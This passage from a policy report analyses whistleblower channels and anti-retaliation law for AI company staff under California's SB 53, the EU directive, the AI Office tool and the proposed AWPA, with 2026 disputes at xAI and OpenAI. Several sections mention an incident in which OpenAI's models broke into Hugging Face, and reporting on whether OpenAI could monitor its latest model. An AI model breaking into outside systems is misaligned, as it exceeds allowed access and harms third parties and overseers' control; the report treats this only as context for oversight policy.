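It does require the company to share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. That gives the board a chance to notice a pattern, but reports can reach it slowly. A company could meet the requirement by briefing its directors in January and again on 30 June, in which case they might learn of the tester's March report four months after she sent it.

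There is an exception for accused leaders. If an employee alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the duty to share does not apply "with respect to that officer or director". The other directors still receive the report, so an accusation against the chief executive should reach people who can act on it. But the exception has several weaknesses:

- It removes the duty to show the report to the accused person without forbidding anyone to show it to them.
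- It depends on what the reporter alleges. If she writes that her team skipped a test, not knowing that the chief technology officer ordered this, the chief technology officer receives the report as usual.
- It covers only the quarterly sharing. Nothing in the clause stops an accused officer from running the process, choosing the investigator or supervising the person who writes the monthly updates.

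A better clause would bar anyone whose conduct is in question, and anyone who works for them, from receiving or handling the report. It would also apply when the reporter did not know that an officer was involved and the investigator discovers it.

The process is also hard to enforce, because the civil penalty for breaking a framework does not apply to it. SB 53 lets a court award legal fees to someone who wins a case over the whistleblower section, but an anonymous reporter who sues because she never received her monthly updates will usually have to reveal her name.

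### Choosing a recipient

Neither SB 53 nor the directive requires people to report internally first. Under the directive, member states must encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation, but she may still go directly to an authority.

| Recipient | Main advantage | Main weakness | Legal protection for the reporter |
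|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Can fix the problem at once and probably understands it | May have caused it | Both California laws; less certain under the directive, which refers to designated channels |
| Independent office in the company | Can investigate outside the reporter's own team | Executives may control its budget and can overrule it | The directive; section 1102.5 if the office can investigate; SB 53 less clearly |
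| Board | Can overrule executives | Meets rarely and relies on executives for information | Probably both California laws, because the board has authority over employees |
| Regulator | Can demand documents or seek penalties | May be slow or lack technical staff | California laws and the directive, for the authorities each one covers |
| Legislator | Can hold hearings and change the law | Cannot order a company to stop a release | Unclear under SB 53; AWPA would cover any member or committee of Congress |
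| Public | Can put pressure on a company within days | Nobody can take the information back | The directive, under strict conditions |

SB 53 does not make clear whether it protects a report to an independent office. Inside the company, it protects a report to someone with authority over the reporter, or to another "covered employee" who can investigate or correct the problem. An ethics officer with no responsibility for AI safety may not fit either category. Neither might an outside firm that runs a hotline, which the directive expressly allows. A court would probably still protect a person who used the process SB 53 requires, since the act requires courts to interpret it liberally.

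LawAI points out that SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority" without defining the term, so it may not protect reports to members of Congress. An employee who wants to tell her senator about a danger that involves no violation of law should get legal advice first.

Outside evaluators need their own reporting route because they have no manager at the developer. Charnock and colleagues propose one for evaluators who work inside a company. A senior employee responsible for safety would review their findings, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that failed too, particularly serious concerns would go to a government body. This order makes sense for ordinary findings, but evaluators would need permission to skip a stage when a dangerous release is days away.

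### The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. It was the first official channel anywhere dedicated to AI, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). Employees, contractors, shareholders, board members and others can use it if they have a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models or to certain AI systems that the office supervises.

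According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, a person can submit a report and supporting documents in any official EU language, anonymously if they wish. They can then use a secure inbox to follow the case and answer questions without giving their name.

*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that the AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to decide within fourteen working days whether it can handle the case. The Office promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Seven working days is slightly longer than the directive's seven days, but the second deadline is a useful addition because the reporter soon learns whether she needs to go elsewhere.

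Three designated staff members receive all reports, and they need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI considers these commitments unusually strong for an EU body, but it advised on the channel's policies and acknowledges it cannot verify how the protections work in practice.

People in California can also use the tool, but the directive protects against retaliation only those whose contracts fall under EU law. SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators as recipients, and it is uncertain whether a foreign body counts as a "government agency" under section 1102.5. AIWI notes that some Americans may qualify for protection through the SEC's whistleblower programme, which has its own procedure. Otherwise, a Californian who writes to the AI Office relies mainly on its promise of confidentiality.

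The Commission also runs a complaints tool, which an insider could easily mistake for the whistleblower tool. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a notice from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, explains that anyone can use the complaints tool, with or without a professional connection, but that complaints are not anonymous. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page says not to use it for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of general-purpose model providers. A tester who used this tool to report a missing risk assessment would give her name and get no decision on the substance.

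Insiders could matter a great deal to this regulator. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post" (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The AI Office's reporting tool had been open for eight months by then. Someone may have used it to warn about OpenAI's testing without Benifei knowing, because the AI Office would keep such a warning confidential.

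### California's Attorney General

SB 53 lets covered employees use the Attorney General's existing hotline for reporting all kinds of legal violations. Under section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, the Attorney General refers calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. For a report that a developer broke SB 53, the Attorney General is presumably that authority, since nobody else can sue for the penalty.

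It is less clear what happens to a report about a danger that breaks no law. LawAI observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. SB 53 protects the researcher who sends such a warning, but the official who receives it may only have the power to pass it on. The Attorney General may send employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after "strongly" considering any risk to trade secrets or security.

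LawAI also criticises the external channels for having no confidentiality requirements. This is a little unfair in the hotline's case, because section 1102.7 requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review. The protection is still much more limited than the directive's, which lasts throughout a case.

Another state body, the Office of Emergency Services, takes reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. It must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. An employee who reports a violation to the office can rely on section 1102.5 because the office is a government agency. SB 53 does not list it as a recipient for warnings about danger.

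From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the governor with anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' reports. This yearly report will be one of the few ways for outsiders to learn whether anyone uses the channel, because SB 53 exempts the employees' reports from California's public records law.

The yearly report may not reveal much. It only has to cover reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, so it could leave out a backlog of unreviewed ones, and the act doesn't specify which figures to include. Ganz and Koch recommend publishing the number of cases, their outcomes and how long they took. Even a count may be sensitive while the law covers so few companies. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only one large frontier developer from public information, OpenAI, so a figure for "large developers" would have described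 OpenAI alone.

### Whether recipients can judge a report

An official can discover a skipped test by asking for the results, but only a specialist can judge whether a completed test was too weak to reveal what the model can do.

The AI Office has the strongest powers for this of any recipient described here. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. If a tester reports that a company used a weak test, the office could in principle run a better one.

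The EU unit that uses these powers has only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. They have to cover every major developer and several kinds of risk, so only a handful can be specialists in, say, biological weapons. California is further behind. LawAI wrote in early 2026 that the state's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services both still needed access to specialist expertise.

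Investigators also need access as well as expertise. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident inside OpenAI's offices, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators had so much material that they had to leave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An official with only a whistleblower's four-page summary is in a much weaker position than those investigators were.

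Inside a company, the people who understand a report best are often those whose work it criticises. A board can avoid this conflict of interest by hiring an outside evaluator to examine a disputed test. A regulator could do the same, provided the evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for future access.

The person reporting can also make the recipient's job easier by stating what the company promised, what it did instead, which records would confirm this and what evidence would show that the report is wrong. The report should give the release date near the top.

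### How anonymity works and fails

An anonymous channel usually works through a website, where the reporter submits a form without giving a name or email address and receives a case number and password. She uses these to log in later and read questions or updates. SB 53's monthly updates require a system like this, because the company has to reach someone whose name it doesn't know.

The software hides the sender's identity, but people can discover it in other ways. If the reporter uses a work laptop, the company's security logs may record her visit to the site. A file she attaches may contain her username. Her colleagues may recognise her phrasing, or remember that she raised the same objection in a meeting.

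The content of a report often identifies its sender by itself. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who sent an internal report, and notes that SB 53 does not explicitly stop them from trying. It adds that this is easier if a company opens the process only to covered employees, as SB 53 permits, because there are fewer possible senders. Opening it to everyone would make reports from safety staff harder to trace.

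The directive protects identity more broadly. Recipients need a reporter's consent to tell anyone outside the authorised staff her name, or any information from which someone could "directly or indirectly" deduce it. They may disclose it without her consent when the law requires this for an investigation or court case, but they must normally warn her first. A person who reports anonymously is still protected against retaliation if someone later identifies her. But each member state decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports.

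### A document that six people opened

Anonymity can disappear quickly when a report contains details that few people knew. Suppose one of a company's 3,000 employees reports through the anonymous process that an internal memo put a model's success rate on a weapons-related task at 62%, while the company published a figure of 41%. If the memo's access log shows that only six people opened it, the reporter is probably one of those six.

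1. Before anyone checks the log, each employee has a 1 in 3,000 chance of being the sender. Afterwards, each of the six has a 1 in 6 chance, or 17%.
2. A manager remembers that two of the six objected to the release, and considers each of them five times as likely to have reported as each of the other four. The chance is now 5 in 14 (36%) for each objector and 1 in 14 (7%) for each of the others.
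3. The investigator asks a follow-up question through the inbox. The answer includes a detail from a briefing that only three of the six attended, one of them an objector. The chance for that objector rises to 5 in 7, or 71%.

The company reached its 71% estimate without breaking any encryption or asking anyone a direct question. It can't be sure that the objector made the report, but 71% may be enough for a manager to leave them off the next project. On these figures, there is a 29% chance that the manager is punishing the wrong person.

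The reporter could reduce the risk by leaving out the two percentages and saying only that the published result is much better than the internal one. If 40 people had heard about the discrepancy, she would be one of 40 possible sources instead of one of six. But a vaguer report is easier to dismiss, and an investigator may not know which memo to look for.

She could avoid this by giving the exact figures to a regulator that keeps them from the company. The regulator could then request every evaluation memo for the model, perhaps 80 documents, without mentioning the one that matters. The company would learn that the regulator was interested in the model's tests, but it could not use the request to narrow the source to six people. Under the directive, an authority that quoted the 62% figure to the company could breach its duty of confidentiality, because the figure indirectly identifies her.

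An internal investigator has less room for this, particularly if the same executives control the access logs. The investigator can still ask for documents in bulk and avoid questions that only a few people could answer. SB 53's quarterly sharing is another risk, because "disclosures" go to every officer and director the reporter has not accused. The act is unclear on whether they get her exact words. A summary would be safer for her, though it would let whoever writes it soften the complaint.

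### Asking an expert without revealing secrets

AIWI's Third Opinion service is for insiders who are unsure whether they have anything to report. An insider may, for example, have seen an odd test result and be unable to ask colleagues about it without drawing attention to herself. Ganz and Koch describe a secure platform through which she can question independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information. She and AIWI choose the experts together.

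The insider has to turn her concern into a general question that doesn't describe her company's model or its score. She might ask what kinds of test would show that a model can give real help with a virus, and what mistakes make the results look worse than they are. The answer could show her that she had misread the result. It could also support a reasonable belief, since she could later explain that she had checked her reasoning with a specialist.

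The expert can judge only the question, so a badly framed one may get a reassuring answer that doesn't fit the facts. A very specific question can reveal confidential information. SB 53 also doesn't list outside experts as recipients of reports, so an insider who accidentally reveals confidential details to one may have no protection. Telling a lawyer those details is safer, and AIWI keeps a list of lawyers who advise AI insiders, often for free.

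Official channels could offer some of the same help. AIWI expects the AI Office to advise people on whether its tool is the right place for their concern, and to give feedback even on reports that turn out not to involve a violation. In AIWI's 2025 survey of people at frontier AI companies, one anonymous respondent wanted a dedicated channel where sharing information was certain to be "authorized and appropriate". A couple of quotations can't show how common that wish is, but they suggest that uncertainty about the rules keeps some people quiet even before they worry about retaliation.

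### Going public

The directive protects people who make information public in three situations:

- They have already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
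- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because someone may destroy evidence or because the authority is itself involved.

These conditions are strict. An employee isn't entitled to go to a newspaper just because she fears her employer's reaction to an internal report, since she can go to an authority instead. The authority may take three to six months to answer. If she reports to her employer first and waits for feedback, the total could exceed nine months. A tester who expects a dangerous release next week would have to rely on the emergency condition. As with any report under the directive, she would also need reasonable grounds to believe that her information concerned a breach of EU law in one of the listed fields.

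The United States lets some employees take a disclosure directly to the public, so Gitau and colleagues are too sweeping when they call this unprecedented. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to cut security on flights, because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure. But the law in that case protects only government employees. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect two Boeing employees who had gone to a newspaper. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure either, even when the danger is imminent.

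The two papers that AIWI published with the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment in July 2026 differ on whether to change this. In their guide, Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international best practice protects public disclosure in cases of grave danger or persistent inaction, but they don't recommend it, because they see no US precedent. Gitau and colleagues, who include Ganz and Koch, also see no precedent but ask Congress to add the protection to AWPA. Neither paper explains the difference. Perhaps the guide is meant to propose what a typical legislature might accept, while the other paper lists improvements to one bill.

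Gitau and colleagues' proposal resembles the directive but is broader. It would protect a person who had reported only inside the company and seen no adequate action within a "reasonable period". Under the directive, she would be expected to try an authority as well. The proposal would also cover someone who reasonably believed either that reporting internally would be futile, lead to retaliation or lead to the concealment of evidence, or that there was an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.

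The main objection to public disclosure is that it can't be undone. An engineer who publishes test results to prove that a model can help build a weapon may also show people how to use it for that purpose. If the details of a security flaw are published before the company fixes it, they could help a thief steal the model, and any trade secrets disclosed would reach competitors. A mistaken warning also does more harm when it is made public than when it goes only to a regulator.

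Gitau and colleagues reply that their conditions keep official channels as the normal route. They argue that without protection for going public, a whistleblower whose official channels have plainly failed must either stay within them or speak out and lose all protection. They also present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation, since companies could innovate freely while insiders alerted the public to any risks.

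The first reply is persuasive, particularly in the United States, where the official recipient may lack the power or expertise to act. Publicity can also change a company's behaviour within days, as it did with OpenAI's exit agreements, although contract terms are much easier to change than a safety programme. The argument about regulation is weaker, because newspaper readers cannot inspect a model or order a company to withdraw it. A public warning therefore works best when a regulator can follow it up.

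The proposal deals with the security objection only by excluding classified information, but most dangerous information at an AI company isn't classified, because it belongs to a private business. A more careful provision would protect a person who revealed that a danger existed and how the company had responded, but not one who published working instructions, model weights or an unfixed security flaw when the warning did not require it. The engineer could then tell a reporter that the model had failed a weapons test and that the company was releasing it anyway, while sending the test transcripts only to an authority.

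## What counts as retaliation and how it is proved

An employee can report to the right recipient, with good grounds, and still lose her job a week later. To get a legal remedy, she has to link the job loss to her report, and her employer usually holds the evidence. Whistleblower statutes differ in how strong the link must be, who has to prove it and what she gets if she succeeds.

### Forms of retaliation

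AWPA's list of prohibited acts begins with discharge, demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting and harassment, and ends with discrimination "in any other manner". Ganz and Koch add punitive transfers, probation, reduced duties or hours, and withheld promotions or training. Several forms matter particularly at AI companies:

- **Lost equity.** Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Equity vests over several years, so a dismissal can cost an employee several times her annual salary.
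- **Visa loss.** Many staff are on visas that depend on an employer's sponsorship, most often the H-1B. After a dismissal, an H-1B worker generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country.
- **Poor reviews.** A low rating can reduce the next bonus or equity grant. It also gives the company a document to cite if it dismisses her later.
- **Lost access.** A manager can take a tester off a project or cut her access to a model without changing her pay or title.
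- **Legal threats.** A lawyer's letter about confidentiality can silence someone who would win in court, because she can't afford to find out.

Visa loss is especially hard to repair. A court can award back pay two years later, but by then a worker who lost her visa may have had to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues propose that the ban on retaliation in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA) explicitly mention immigration status. They also propose that the Department of Homeland Security let a worker stay and work for up to two years if documents credibly show that retaliation put her status at risk. This permission would be renewable while her complaint is pending.

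Ganz and Koch's version depends on reasonable cause to believe that "the disclosed behaviour occurred". Read literally, this would require the person who made the report to support the safety warning itself before she could stay. It could exclude someone whose report was reasonable but mistaken, so the version based on retaliation is better.

### The two-step proof

AWPA uses a two-step test for retaliation, which Ganz and Koch also recommend:

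1. The employee shows that her protected report was a "contributing factor" in what happened to her. She has to make this more likely than not, a standard lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence.
2. The employer then has to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons if she had never reported.

A contributing factor doesn't have to be the main reason. Suppose a tester misses two deadlines and also tells the Attorney General about a skipped safety test. Her manager recommends firing her because she is "unreliable, and now she's gone to the state". The report contributed to the decision even if the deadlines mattered more. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), which concerned the same standard in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US Supreme Court held that a whistleblower does not have to prove "retaliatory intent". So the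 company can be liable even if the manager has no grudge against the tester and removes her because her report upset a customer.

The second step is hard for the employer. The law attaches no percentage to "clear and convincing", but suppose it means about 75%. If the evidence makes it 60% likely that the company would have fired the tester for missed deadlines anyway, the company would win under the ordinary standard but lose under this one. To win, it would need something like a written warning from before the report, or records showing that it had fired other testers for missing deadlines.

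Under the test, the employee still has to show that her report met the statute's conditions. She also has to show that someone involved in the decision knew or suspected that she had reported, which can be difficult if she used an anonymous channel.

SB 53 has the same two steps, but the remedies differ.

| | AWPA | SB 53 | Ganz and Koch's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's burden | Contributing factor, more likely than not | The same | The same |
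| Employer's burden | Clear and convincing evidence | The same | The same |
| 90-day presumption | No | No | Yes |
| Injunction before judgment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compensation | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and other losses | Not specified | All losses, ideally with double back pay |
| Employee's legal fees | Employer pays if she wins | Court may order employer to pay if she wins | Employer pays if she wins, and she never pays the employer's |
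| Time limit for a claim | Six years, or three from discovering key facts if later, up to ten in total | Not specified | At least three years |

SB 53's strongest protection is the injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. An employee can ask for one as soon as she brings her case, and the court must grant appropriate temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. The judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues as well as the harm to her, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The company can still discipline or dismiss her for conduct unrelated to her claim.

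Gitau and colleagues want to add injunctions to AWPA by copying section 98.7 of the California Labor Code, under which the Labor Commissioner asks the court for the order. California's SB 53 looks like a better model because employees can ask the court themselves without waiting for an official.

### A presumption for the first 90 days

Timing is often the best evidence an employee has. Under a 90-day presumption, a court assumes that a dismissal or other reprisal within 90 days of a report happened because of the report, unless the employer shows otherwise. California introduced this presumption in a 2023 law, SB 497, and both AIWI papers recommend it for AI legislation.

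Ganz and Koch write that the law should treat any adverse action in this period as unlawful retaliation "by default". Gitau and colleagues' draft clause presumes only that the employer acted because of the report, which helps the employee with the first step but still lets the employer win at the second. The EU Whistleblowing Directive goes further and has no 90-day limit. Once a person shows that she reported and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had duly justified grounds.

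A manager can get around a fixed period by waiting until day 91. A fixed period can also miss retaliation through annual reviews. If a company reviews staff every December, an employee who reports a concern in March won't get a retaliatory poor rating until about nine months later. She can still try to prove the connection, but without the presumption.

Employers could object that a safety tester may make protected reports every month, so the presumption would apply almost any time the company disciplined her. This would be a serious problem if the company could not rebut the presumption, but a company with dated records of her misconduct would have a good chance of rebutting it.

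### Agreements that discourage reports

Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can stop employees from reporting at all. An employee who has signed one, as many did at OpenAI before 2024, may not know that a court would refuse to enforce it against a protected disclosure, or may know but not want to pay a lawyer to prove it.

AWPA would stop an employer from enforcing such an agreement against someone who made a protected disclosure. It would also bar companies from using arbitration clauses, signed before any dispute, to keep these cases out of court. But Gitau and colleagues point out that the ban on enforcement helps only people who know their rights and are willing to take the risk. They want to prohibit the agreements themselves, following a rule the SEC adopted in 2011.

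SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with the agency's staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC doesn't have to show that the agreement stopped anyone. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC said it knew of no one whom the form had stopped.

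The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, so it can cover a privately held AI developer. But it protects only communications with the SEC about securities violations. A contract could comply with the rule by making a clear exception for the SEC and still leave an engineer afraid to tell another agency that a model might help someone make a weapon.

Gitau and colleagues' version would ban any agreement that an employee "could reasonably" understand as restricting any report that AWPA protects, even if the company never tries to enforce it. SB 53's ban on such contracts protects only covered employees, which excludes contractors and most other staff.

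### Three disputes from 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues say almost no one can prove that the firing was retaliation. They mention no lawsuit. The date and source of the discrimination complaint would be important evidence, since a complaint made before her objections would help the company much more than one made afterward.

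Devin Kim, an engineer who joined Elon Musk's company xAI in April 2024, sued it and its current owner, SpaceX, in California on 9 June 2026. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by Kim's lawyers, describes his repeated warnings that the company's chatbot, Grok, could help people make bombs or biological weapons and discriminated between racial groups. His supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly replied that "AI safety is useless". Ba fired him on 15 September 2025, the week Kim was due to present his safety work to the company's leaders.

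The lawsuit alleges that Musk expected proper testing and that Ba ignored his instructions. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, so the public account comes almost entirely from Kim. He wants damages and, according to Leodex's *xAI Engineer Sues Elon Musk Over Grok Safety Warnings and Wrongful Termination*, the return of equity he forfeited. No ruling on his claims is publicly known.

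The third dispute concerns Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whose dismissals from OpenAI became public on 1 October 2026. OpenAI first said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). A week later the three published a four-page letter and gave their own accounts on social media. The table draws on NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

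| | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
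| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it |

Korbak says the company told him this orally and gave no details. The three also deny leaking concerns to *The Information*, which had published an article in September about whether OpenAI could monitor its latest model. They believe they were fired for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. They say former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

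OpenAI denies this. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo it shared with NPR, the company said it "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' safety recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns. Neither the memo nor the public statements specified what the three had done. The October reports mention no lawsuit.

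SB 53 was in force by then, but the three could struggle to use it. METR is not on the statute's list of recipients, so conversations with its investigators may not count as protected reports, even if those conversations were part of Korbak's job. A claim would be stronger if it relied on pre-dismissal warnings to managers about a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. The letter can't serve as such a warning because the three published it after the dismissals.

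### The two-step test applied to Kim's case

Kim's case is the easiest of the three to test because his lawyers have given approximate dates for his warnings. SB 53 took effect more than three months after his dismissal, so he relies on older law, including section 1102.5. California applies the same two-step test to claims under that section.

Before the first step, Kim has to show that he reported what he reasonably believed was a violation of law. This may be the weakest part of his case. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight cites laws on consumer protection, internet regulation and weapons control, among other fields. Kim understood that Grok's answers could break weapons laws if xAI gave instructions to users it knew, or had reason to know, were planning violence. xAI could reply that Kim was describing a future risk and had no such user in mind.

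Ba allegedly misrepresented a coding model in August 2025 to avoid testing that EU law required, until Musk intervened. This allegation sounds more like a clear violation, but section 1102.5 doesn't cover breaches of foreign law, so a report about it would also have to reveal a breach of American law for the section to protect it.

If Kim made a protected report, the first step looks fairly strong on his account. He raised the weapons risk again around July 2025. A warning in July would have come 46 to 76 days before his dismissal, within California's 90-day period. Ba had expressed contempt for safety work, and in the dismissal meeting he allegedly made several accusations and then withdrew them. Changing explanations can suggest a different real reason. But Kim had been complaining since December 2024, so xAI could argue that it had tolerated his views for nine months.

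The second step depends on facts that are not yet public:

- xAI's account of the dismissal meeting, and any evidence for the accusations Ba made there.
- The date on which someone decided to dismiss Kim, and whether his presentation was already planned.
- Whether Ba knew about the July warning, which Kim had discussed with another team leader. This matters for the first step too.
- Any written criticism of Kim's work from before the summer of 2025.
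- What happened to colleagues who raised similar concerns.

xAI might meet the clear and convincing standard if it had a written plan from June to close Kim's team, but a plan written on 14 September would probably not be enough. The lawsuit describes Kim as a highly valued employee whom xAI promoted within a year, which would make a sudden dismissal for poor work harder to explain.

### What a report could cost an engineer

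Even if an employee wins her retaliation case, the court might not compensate her for unvested equity she lost. Gitau and colleagues think AWPA would probably allow this compensation, but they describe the case law as thin and contested. They cite a recent California decision, *Shah v. Skillz*, in which the court held that stock options are not wages.

An example shows how much this matters. An engineer earns $250,000 a year in cash and has $2 million in equity that will vest evenly over the next four years. She is considering whether to report a skipped test. The example assumes that:

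- The chance that the company fires her for reporting is 30%.
- If it does, she loses all her unvested equity and a year's cash pay, a total of $2.25 million.
- If she sues, her chance of winning is 40%.
- If she wins, she gets double her lost cash pay, or $500,000, and nothing for the equity.

The award covers 22% of her loss, close to the 20–30% that Gitau and colleagues give as an example of an inadequate remedy. The two probabilities are invented, and success rates in other industries would support a lower chance of winning.

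Her expected cost is the chance of retaliation multiplied by her loss minus the expected award:

30% × ($2.25 million − 40% × $500,000) = $615,000

The next table changes one part of the law at a time.

| Change in the law | Assumed effect | Expected cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $615,000 | None |
| 90-day presumption | Chance of winning rises to 60% | $585,000 | $30,000 |
| Early injunction | Half of those fired keep their jobs during a two-year case | $420,000 | $195,000 |
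| Equity counted once | Award rises to $2.5 million | $375,000 | $240,000 |
| Heavier penalties for employers | Chance of retaliation falls to 15% | $307,500 | $307,500 |
| All lost equity doubled | Award rises to $4.5 million | $135,000 | $480,000 |

Doubling all the lost equity reduces the cost most. Gitau and colleagues propose doubling back pay, including equity, but a court might count only the equity that would have vested before judgment. In a two-year case, that equity is worth $1 million, so the award would be $2.5 million, the same as if the court had counted all the lost equity without doubling it. If the court doubled everything, an engineer with a 50% chance of winning would have an expected award equal to her entire loss, though an employer could object that this goes too far.

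The presumption alone saves her little because the award it helps her win is small. Once the award includes the equity, the same rise in her chance of winning, from 40% to 60%, saves her another $150,000, and the expected cost falls to $225,000. Lawmakers who want the presumption to matter to senior staff need to include equity in the award as well.

The ranking also depends on her chance of winning. If that chance is only 10%, counting the equity once saves $60,000, while the injunction saves about $160,000 because she keeps her pay and half her equity vests during the case. But a judge might be less willing to grant an injunction in such a weak case, so the $160,000 estimate is probably too high.

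The effect of heavier penalties is the most speculative entry in the table. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million, a hundred times the engineer's award in the basic example. The proposal would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, with up to one year in prison, or up to five if the victim had reported a substantial and specific danger. The five-year maximum would apply in many cases because AWPA deals mainly with such dangers. Nobody knows whether these penalties would halve retaliation, and the threat of prison could also make managers afraid to dismiss someone for real misconduct.

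The example leaves out legal bills, stress and damage to her career. If she had to pay a lawyer $200,000 after losing, her expected cost would rise by $36,000 (30% × 60% × $200,000). Rules that make the employer pay her legal fees when she wins don't remove this cost, though they make it easier to find a lawyer who will wait for payment. Even the lowest figure in the table is a lot to risk for a report whose benefits go mostly to other people.

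### Separating leaks from reports

AI companies have good reasons to dismiss people who leak, because competitors and attackers could use the information. Investigating failures also requires companies to trust staff with sensitive information. OpenAI said of the October firings that it "cannot do the work in front of us without a high degree of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

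The two-step test lets a company dismiss a whistleblower for real misconduct, but it doesn't define misconduct. If a company's confidentiality policy forbids sharing any confidential information without permission, a report to the Attorney General violates it, and the company can describe the report as a leak. The policy therefore needs an exception for protected reports that names who may receive them. An engineer could then send a test result to the Attorney General without violating the policy, but sending it to a friend at a rival company would still be a leak.

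The amount of information an employee takes matters too. A report about a skipped test might need the company's written promise, the test schedule and a few messages. If she also copies 4,000 unrelated files, the company could reasonably discipline her for the copying, even though it is not allowed to punish her for reporting.

It is harder to tell an unauthorised disclosure from a frank answer that management disliked when an employee is speaking to an outside evaluator, because sharing confidential information with evaluators is sometimes part of the employee's job. To make this easier, the company could agree in writing with the evaluator and its own staff, before an investigation begins, on which systems and documents they may discuss, and then keep a record of what they share. If OpenAI has such an agreement and record, they might settle much of the dispute over Korbak.

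Another useful check is whether the employer treats similar conduct consistently. Wang says she still had access to an executive's email because IT had not completed her request to remove it. Evidence would include that request, the record of what she opened and when, and how OpenAI treated other employees who similarly used old access. If OpenAI had only warned them, it would have trouble showing clearly that it would have fired her regardless of her views on safety.

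A company that fears an imminent leak can act quickly without firing anyone. It can cut off the suspected employee's access the same day and keep her on full pay, with her equity still vesting, while someone outside her management line investigates. The investigator would give her the allegations in writing and check whether she had recently raised a concern. This costs the company a few weeks' pay if she did leak, but if she did not, it avoids a wrongful dismissal and gives her colleagues less reason to keep quiet.

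## What AI companies have put in place and what is known of its use

By 3 June 2026, only two of nine leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published a whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had described their internal rules mainly in answers to questionnaires from the institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute gave all nine companies 0 out of 10 for measuring and reporting how well their channels work.

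### The policies compared

The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI come mostly from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a set of multiple-choice answers about documents that outsiders cannot read. Meta's entries come from the 2026 questionnaire.

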